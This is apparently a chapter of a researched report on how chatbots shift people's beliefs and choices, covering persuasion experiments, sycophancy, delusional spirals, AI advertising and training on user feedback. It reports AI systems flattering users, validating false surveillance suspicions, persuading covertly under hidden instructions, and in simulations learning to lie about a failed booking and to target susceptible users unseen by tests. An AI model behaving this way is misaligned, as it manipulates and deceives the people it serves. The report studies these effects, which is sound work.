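The risk also depends on what a person has already learned. Helen used to teach, and she could build an argument long before she had a chatbot. Her son is still learning how, so he could miss the practice altogether, a problem that some medical educators call "never-skilling". Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study of students fixing computer code with AI. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did better, while the others asked vague questions, relied on the AI too much, and followed it down unproductive paths.

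## How far can conversation with an AI move beliefs and self-understanding?

Helen's conversations with the chatbot could change her view of the tests by giving her arguments against it, or strengthen it by agreeing with her. In experiments, arguing with a chatbot for a few minutes can shift political opinions considerably, but most of the shift fades within months, and politics comes up in a small share of ordinary chats. Agreement is easier to find, because chatbots often side with their users and people tend to like being agreed with.

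### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. UK adults rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations took nine minutes on average, and participants' ratings moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than those of a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

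Across more than 91,000 conversations, the researchers compared different models, training methods and instructions:

| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Software that picks the reply it predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
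| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.59 |
| Information about the user | +0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size. The difference between them probably comes from post-training, the second stage of a model's training. Each tenfold increase in computing added 1.59 points, so a developer who relied on size alone to match that difference would need to multiply the computing by:

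10^(3.50 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 160

Even this may be optimistic, because model size predicted persuasiveness among models the researchers had trained in the same way, but not reliably among commercial models.

A group with little money could still use the second method in the table. It raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

Personalisation made little difference, adding no more than 1 point by any method. The models received the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further details such as age and political party. So a chatbot that knew Helen used to teach might gain little by mentioning it. However, these models had only a short profile of each person, not months of earlier chats.

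The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

When the models made more claims, they often made more errors. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to use facts. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make information up reduced its accuracy without increasing its persuasiveness. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5, but that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

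### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The study's 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the gap was 4.1 points, though their improvement could be due to chance.

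The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to similar speeds and lengths. Normally it answered within a second, in 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides, but the limit changed several things at once. A long, instant reply may also look more expert, or leave people less time to think of objections. Participants were poor at spotting errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had lied.

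A chatbot can affect what people do as well as what they say they think. In another of the team's experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7p more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But changes in attitudes and actions do not always go together, and conversations that contain many facts seem to be less effective at getting people to act.

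Much of the change in opinion disappears with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later.

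A lasting shift of 1.9 points after one short conversation is still notable. Someone who was only trying to please the researchers would have little reason to keep reporting a changed view for months. But the researchers paid these people to focus, for a median of 14 minutes, on an argument they hadn't asked for.

### Voters and conspiracy theories

In a study by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), a short chat with an AI chatbot moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots that supported Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters towards him, and chatbots that supported Harris moved Trump's voters towards her. Petrova (2025) writes in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that such chatbots often had larger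 effects than television advertisements.

Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. They might have been less guarded without the warning, or they might have closed the chat. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that even a model instructed to be truthful can spread more inaccuracies on one side, because of gaps in what it has learned.

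The same ability can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and they could still detect the effect two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials, more than twice the effect of the slanted writing assistants in the 2023 experiment on social media. Other research has found that chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the outcome depends on who writes the instructions and how accurate the model is.

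### Eight weeks with a secretly slanted chatbot

Velez and colleagues studied how much a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters from three US states. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks.

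One version of the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally, such as in a chat about jobs. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

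The hidden version had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. The effect on the people they reached was therefore about:

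0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

If the hidden remarks had reached everyone, their effect would have roughly doubled, but it would still have been a fifth of the open conversation's. Passing remarks may not persuade people much. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect right afterwards, whereas many of the hidden remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey.

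X's algorithmic feed moved political attitudes over three times as far in seven weeks as the hidden chatbot did in eight. The studies covered different subjects, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a feed can show political posts to someone who came for football scores, while a chatbot that keeps bringing up basic income seems odd.

Even with so few remarks, users were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests a further drawback for the company, since a chatbot is less able to persuade people who think it is politically biased.

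The result is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but it covers only one issue and deliberately restrained instructions. People who raise a subject themselves are more exposed. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version with a hidden positive slant moved their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

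Helen is in a similar position, because she asked about testing. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on any political or social issue.

### Accurate summaries that shift opinions

A chatbot can influence someone who only wants information, even if nobody has told it to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote an ordinary version, a liberal one and a conservative one. All were factually accurate but differed in framing and emphasis.

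Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), their average answers were:

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The ordinary summaries moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia. That is about half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries, although the request had no political content.

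Separate analyses of liberals, moderates and conservatives weaken this finding. The ordinary summaries had no significant effect on any of the three groups, and further tests gave moderate evidence of no effect. The comparison also can't show which account was fairer, because Wikipedia's editors make choices about emphasis too.

Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, calls the effects modest in Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. His team chose obscure events because people already have firm opinions about famous ones, and he would expect no effect for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Helen knows schools well but may not know the research on testing, so a summary of it could influence her view of the evidence more easily than her view of schools.

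### Why training on approval produces agreement

When Helen asks whether she is overreacting about her son, she may hope to hear that she isn't. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training on human ratings can produce it even if nobody intends it.

Suppose raters compare two replies to Helen, one that agrees with her and one that questions her reasoning, and 60% prefer the agreement. In a standard mathematical description of this training, the odds that the model agrees change as follows:

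odds after training = odds before training × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^k

The number k is larger when developers push the model harder towards high ratings, and smaller when they keep it closer to its earlier behaviour. If the model used to agree half the time, its odds of agreeing were 1. With k at 5, the raters' mild preference for agreement raises those odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the model agrees 88% of the time.

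People seem to prefer sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on user ratings or measures success by returning users therefore has a reason to tolerate sycophancy.

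The study also tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The version published in *Science* reports that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to The Decoder. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

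The human answers came from Reddit users and advice columnists, strangers who may be harsher than the friends people would otherwise ask. The forum's verdicts also reflect mostly American norms. Still, some of the actions the models endorsed involved deception or harm to others, and friendliness is a poor reason to endorse those.

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects users. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their actions or didn't. On seven-point scales, people whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

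That was a 10% drop in willingness to make amends. The Decoder's "up to 28%" matches the result for a separate group of 804 people, who imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. People probably know more about their own conflicts and care more about the other person, so one conversation would influence them less.

The agreeable model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may partly explain its effect, and it suggests how a chatbot could help instead. If Helen had argued with her son's teacher, a chatbot could ask her how the teacher saw the meeting. Making the replies sound more machine-like or telling people that an AI had written them didn't reduce the effect.

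Both groups in the live experiment talked to an AI, so the results compare two styles of chatbot. They can't show whether people are worse off with a sycophantic chatbot than with no chatbot, or with a friend who takes their side. The researchers also measured intentions straight afterwards and did not follow up to see who apologised.

### Stronger opinions and higher self-regard

Agreement has similar effects on political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants briefly discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot that either affirmed or questioned their view. The affirming chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one did the opposite. People who talked to the affirming chatbot also rated themselves further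 above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

In the third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), some versions of an agreeable chatbot supplied facts on the user's side, and others only offered validation. The one-sided facts were the main cause of the stronger opinions, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. Helen might not notice if a chatbot mentioned only the studies that supported her, though she would probably notice if it called her brilliant.

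Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the questioning one was highly biased. This makes sycophancy harder to resist than open persuasion, since people don't guard against bias they don't notice. It also creates a problem for developers who want a chatbot to broaden people's views, because the conversations that made participants less extreme were the ones they liked less.

### When the conversation goes on for weeks

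Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) use the term **socioaffective alignment** for a problem in lasting relationships with an AI. Developers usually try to make an AI do what its user wants, but over many conversations the AI partly shapes those wants. Kirk is quoted in *Role Reversals* (Communications of the ACM) as saying that AI systems "actively shape and influence our preferences over time".

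The simulated news feeds raised the same difficulty, because a recommender could score well by changing what its users liked. With a chatbot, the change may also affect what a person expects of other people. If Helen gets instant reassurance every time she worries about her son, she may start to find a friend's awkward questions tiresome. She could then sincerely rate the chatbot highly, but her rating would partly reflect a taste the chatbot had helped create.

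*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the first experimental evidence on this question. In a trial of 1,364 people, three groups discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a fourth group had no AI conversations.

By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt better understood by the AI as the weeks went on, although it kept no memory of earlier chats.

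A fifth of a point is a small difference, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. People did not spend less time with others. They also did not rate themselves more highly than the average person, although people had done so after the short political chats. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. This seems somewhat inconsistent with the finding about apologies, though someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more.

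Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's false belief and a chatbot's agreement reinforce each other over a long conversation. News reports and doctors have described people who came to believe that others were conspiring against them or that they had a special mission, sometimes with serious consequences. These cases came to public attention because something went wrong, so they show that such harm can happen but not how often. The cause can also be hard to establish, because someone may turn to a chatbot as a result of a delusion they are already developing, and the chatbot may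 then make it worse.

A simple calculation shows how selective agreement could mislead even a careful person. Suppose Helen thinks that yearly tests make children more anxious at every school, but the truth is that this happens at half of them. She considers both possibilities equally likely and asks for examples. The chatbot gives her five schools, all of which fit her theory. If she takes them for a random selection, she should update her odds like this:

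odds that her theory is right = 1 × (1 ÷ 0.5)⁵ = 32

She is now 97% sure of something false. Every example was true and she reasoned correctly from them, but she wrongly assumed that the chatbot had not picked them to suit her. A random selection of five schools would have had a 97% chance of including at least one that contradicted her.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this argument and tests it with a task in which people try to discover a rule about numbers. The 105 people who used GPT with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, a small increase compared with how much people varied (a standard deviation of 22.7). Random examples, by contrast, showed people numbers that fitted the true rule but not their guess. The task is also very different from forming a delusion.

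United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another team's model of a longer exchange. A user has a hunch, the AI affirms it, the user returns with a bolder version and the AI affirms that too. In the model, even an imaginary user who reasons perfectly can end up in a spiral. This suggests that spirals do not require gullibility or illness, but the model doesn't measure how many real users experience them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) use chat logs to study how real spirals develop. Researchers need a sample of ordinary conversations to find out how common spirals are.

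### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined such a sample, from one week of consumer conversations with Claude in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which covers three things that could happen to a user:

- forming false beliefs about reality
- making value judgements that are not really the user's own
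- acting against the user's own values.

One of their examples resembles Helen's situation. A person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express the person's position, submitting it doesn't match their values, even though their beliefs and values haven't changed.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. One model removed largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped similar cases and summarised each group, so nobody had to read private chats.

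| What the AI raters found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and perhaps acted on it | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

Severe potential for false beliefs was more common than severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. At the rate in the table's first row, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential.

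These rates could be too high or too low. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a "moderate" case "severe" would count as agreement. Because severe cases are so rare, even a small error rate matters. If the AI wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. The rates could be too low because the initial filter missed about a tenth of relevant conversations, and someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

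In the summaries of conversations with the most serious false beliefs, users interpreted technical glitches or a colleague's behaviour as signs of surveillance, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Claude tended to validate what the user already suspected, seldom inventing facts, and the user came back with a larger suspicion. These examples from the measured conversations follow the pattern in the case reports, though many conversations in the category involved lesser errors, such as excessive confidence about what an ex-partner was thinking.

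Other users asked the AI for complete messages to send to partners or relatives. Some sent them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Some also reported that the messages had damaged the relationship.

In most of these conversations, users asked for the verdict or the script, and deferring to advice is often reasonable. The study had no comparison group of similar people who had asked a friend or no one. It also looked only for potential harm, so it could not count the users whom Claude talked out of a false belief or helped to work out what they wanted.

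Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had left feedback. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise, especially after May 2025, but the people who leave feedback may have changed too. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Someone who rates a drafted message before sending it can judge how well it reads, but doesn't yet know how the other person will respond.

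## Which effects would grow with more capable systems?

Most of the experiments described so far used models that companies have since replaced, so any claim about future systems is partly guesswork. Better models will probably mislead people less often through simple mistakes, but people will also depend on them more and check them less. Other effects depend as much on how companies design their products and make money from them as on what the models can do.

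| Change | Could strengthen | Could weaken | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Reliance without checking | False beliefs caused by mistakes | Experiments with older models, then extrapolation |
| Memory and personalisation | Agreement, and influence that is hard to notice | Homogenisation | Mostly conjecture |
| Agents that choose | Popular or repetitive choices | Attitude shifts from writing | Two studies of choices; conjecture about attitudes |
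| Advertising | Commercial slant | Unequal access to good models | Experiments on short-term effects; conjecture about long-term ones |
| Training on users' reactions | Sycophancy, and targeting of susceptible users | Reliance on the tastes of paid raters | Live tests for agreeable tone; simulations for targeting |
| Models that learn from their users | Shared mistakes | Individual mistakes, which pooling can average out | A mathematical model, simulations and mixed usage data |

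### Fewer errors

When a chatbot is right far more often than the break-even point calculated earlier, deferring to it usually improves people's answers, but they also have less reason to check what it tells them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the long-term effects of AI use and concludes that people who save time at work by using AI can become less critically engaged, particularly when they have high confidence in it.

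Less checking could cancel out some of the benefit of better accuracy:

AI mistakes adopted = AI's error rate × share of its mistakes that people follow

As AI becomes more accurate, people could adopt fewer mistakes from it even if they check it less, at least on questions with a right answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people opened the AI chat and followed its answer on about 42% of the questions where it was wrong. If they instead consulted the AI on every question and never checked, they would follow all of its mistakes, so its error rate would have to fall by 58% to keep the total the same. If the error rate fell from 10% to 2%, people would adopt 2 mistakes per 100 questions instead of 4.2.

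But the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch if relying on AI weakened the expertise people need to supervise it, as Denton and colleagues warn. They also cite researchers who speculate that people who get answers on demand will contribute less to shared knowledge, because much of it is a by-product of people learning things for themselves.

Accuracy helps less with a question like Helen's, because an answer about school testing, like the slanted suggestion about the death penalty, could influence her without containing anything false. If the chatbot had been right about her son's homework a hundred times, she might trust what it says about testing more than she should. This is conjecture, and so is the idea that future models will be much more persuasive. So far, training methods have affected persuasiveness more than model size has.

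### Memory and personalisation

ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats and stored memories. An assistant that had read hundreds of Helen's emails could suggest phrases she already uses, so her comment would sound less like the other parents'. This has some indirect support, since models changed personal stories less when van Nuenen asked them to preserve the author's voice, though he gave them only that instruction, not years of the author's writing.

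The same feature could make influence harder to notice. A mismatch between the assistant's style and the writer's, which annoyed some of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees, may put people on guard. An assistant that wrote in Helen's style would remove that warning. None of the experiments with slanted assistants compared the same argument in the writer's own style and in a generic one, so they can't show how much matching the writer's style matters.

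This could affect readers too. If the education authority received a thousand comments, each in a different style, it would have no obvious sign that one assistant had supplied most of the arguments.

Memory could also increase sycophancy, since an assistant that knows what Helen thinks can more easily agree with her. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Memory might make a chatbot more persuasive too, although the short profiles in the large political experiments added little to persuasiveness.

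### Agents that choose

An AI agent can affect what people do without changing what they think. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents make choices that express a person's tastes.

Their first study used the profiles of 1,000 US Facebook users. The researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that the same person already followed, such as Beyoncé's page and one about grilling, and asked it to pick one. They tested a generic agent, which had no information about the person, and a personalised agent, which had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their posts. They compared the agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs, which would on average preserve the person's existing mix of interests.

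In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents chose the same number for them. This time the personalised agents used a profile that a model had written from each person's ChatGPT messages.

| Difference from the human baseline (effect size, d) | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
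| Facebook pages: variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: variety of topics | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Films, books and podcasts: psychological variety | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Distinctiveness here means choosing less popular things. Psychological variety, in the Facebook study, means choosing pages whose followers have different kinds of personality.

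In the Facebook study, both agents favoured popular pages, but personalisation removed about 60% of the loss of distinctiveness. In the second study, the personalised agents chose less popular items than people chose for themselves, which made their choices more distinctive, but the range of choices was narrower. The paper's title says that agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity, but in the second study neither agent clearly reduced both.

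The distinctiveness measure also has a weakness. Edith Piaf's page had 69 followers in the Facebook data and Eminem's had 12,353, so choosing Piaf counts as more distinctive. But if an agent recommended Piaf to everyone and they all chose her, each person would still score as distinctive. So the personalised agents' high score doesn't prove that people's choices stayed different from one another.

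With most personalised agents, people with unusual tastes were also generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices. Agents matched unusual tastes better when they could see what the person had chosen in the same category, especially when the agents selected all the items at once. However, this information also made the choices narrower and more popular overall.

Matz and colleagues found larger losses when agents picked one item at a time, probably because the best single guess is always the person's favourite. Suppose Helen orders curry seven times out of ten, pizza twice and something new once. An agent that always orders curry will match what she would have chosen 70% of the time. One that orders at random in the same proportions as Helen will match only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The first agent is more accurate on each order, but Helen never gets the pizza. If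 it then learns from her order history, it will find even stronger evidence that she only likes curry.

Google's Gemini can already operate food and ride apps for people on certain phones, and a test version reached the UK, India and Japan in November 2026, according to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026). Users confirm the order themselves, so they can reject a poor choice. But approving one option takes less thought than comparing several, and the UK writers seldom changed the paragraphs that AI wrote for them.

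Agents could weaken the effect of AI writing help on the writer's own opinions. If an agent wrote Helen's whole comment, she would spend less time on its arguments, so her opinion might change less. But the comment could differ more from what she believes. None of these studies tested this.

### Advertising

Companies that sell advertising may have a reason to influence users that has nothing to do with accuracy or good advice. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, measure commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

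influence = P(user gets or chooses the product, with the intervention) − P(same outcome, without it)

They divide this influence into four tiers. Suppose Helen asks how to help her son prepare for the tests.

| Tier | What changes | How it could affect Helen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | Which product appears | The answer names a particular tutoring company |
| 2. Content framing | Which kinds of solution the answer emphasises | The answer recommends paid tutoring and barely mentions sleep or practice at home |
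| 3. Behavioural redirection | What the user does next | The chatbot offers to book a trial lesson through one website |
| 4. Preference shaping | What the user wants over time | After months of such answers, she sees paid tutoring as a normal part of school |

The second tier can help a company without naming it. Suppose 20% of answers recommend tutoring, and 30% of parents who get that advice choose the largest company. If no one else chooses it, its share is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6% of all parents. If 60% of answers recommend tutoring, its share rises to 18%. Helen couldn't discount this influence as she might discount a labeled advertisement, because the answer contains nothing to label.

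The evidence is strongest for the first two tiers. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which 49% of users failed to detect ads placed in a chatbot's answers. In another, persuasion by a language model nearly tripled how often people selected sponsored products. Outsiders can also influence answers without paying the chatbot's owner. By altering web content, researchers made a product 2.5 times as likely to appear in Bing's camera recommendations.

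For the third tier, one study found that AI shopping agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. Agents could therefore make openly labelled advertising less effective and give sellers a reason to pay for less visible kinds.

Qiu and Mei acknowledge that direct evidence of AI shaping commercial preferences is limited. The closest test is Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment on basic income, in which hidden persuasion had very little effect. This is conjecture, but the effect on what people buy could be larger, because people may have weaker views about tutoring companies than about government payments, and a commercial chatbot would have more natural chances to mention products.

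Most advertising in major chatbots today belongs to the first tier. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to some US users on its free and low-cost plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are labelled, separate from the answer and have no influence on it. During the test, the company excluded ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, so Helen would not have seen one beside an answer about education policy if the software correctly classified the topic as political.

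ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By October 2026, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualized revenue was $3 billion after Cyber Monday in late November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

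The system that selects these ads uses a language model to interpret what a user wants over several messages (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Depending on the user's country and settings, it can also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT.

*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is adding labelled ads to AI Mode, its conversational search, in ten more countries, and that ads in the US can now appear with follow-up questions. Microsoft's Copilot shows ads below its answers, while Anthropic says Claude will remain ad-free.

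OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most ad campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or other results, which gives the company a financial interest in what users do next. The company also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. This might lead to useful shopping tools, and advertising pays for free access to better models. But ads that form part of the conversation could be harder to tell apart from the chatbot's own advice.

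### Training on users' reactions

A company can also train a model directly on what its users like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), simulated users talked to a small language model and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback and repeated the process.

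In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because the chat included descriptions of the users' character.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by half a point and lowers everyone else's by half a point. The average rating would change as follows:

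encourage everyone: 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48

encourage only susceptible users: 0.02 × 0.5 = +0.01

Targeting produces a tiny gain, with no loss elsewhere. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change, probably because their questions didn't contain the cues that triggered it.

The researchers' safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it sometimes improved the model's test scores. In another setting, a chatbot learned to say that a failed travel booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter out bad conversations, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of making the booking.

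All these users were simulated, and the models were small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their attempts to train models for high ratings over longer conversations were too unstable to confirm this. More capable models with memory would have more information for identifying susceptible users. Such models might also follow safety rules more reliably.

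An update to GPT-4o later provided evidence for part of the argument. The update, which OpenAI released in April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but a small trial suggested that users liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and said it would add tests for sycophancy before future releases.

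Meta tried a similar signal with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart ("Love") reaction, then used its predictions to train the company's chatbot. They argue that paid raters may not share ordinary users' priorities. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them early were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

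In live tests, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them, and a milder version received 9.7% more. The replies became more positive and bubbly. With too much of this training, the model began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Helpfulness scores fell further as the researchers gave hearts more weight, and safety scores also dropped.

These cases show that user feedback can make a real chatbot more agreeable or effusive. Neither company reported a chatbot that had learned to single out vulnerable people, so the evidence for targeting still comes from simulations.

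Denton and colleagues argue that developers should consider long-term effects on users as well as their immediate satisfaction. The choice of measure would matter a lot, because rewarding a model for return visits could also reward it for making people dependent on it.

### Models that learn from their users

The changes discussed so far each affect people through one model. The influence could also build up over successive models, if people learn from a chatbot and its developers then train the next version on what those people say. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether this feedback loop could trap a whole population in a false belief.

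Their mathematical model works like this:

1. Everyone tries to estimate the same unknown number and makes their own imperfect observations of it.
2. An AI pools everyone's beliefs and tells everyone the result.
3. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice.
4. The AI learns from their updated beliefs, and the process repeats.

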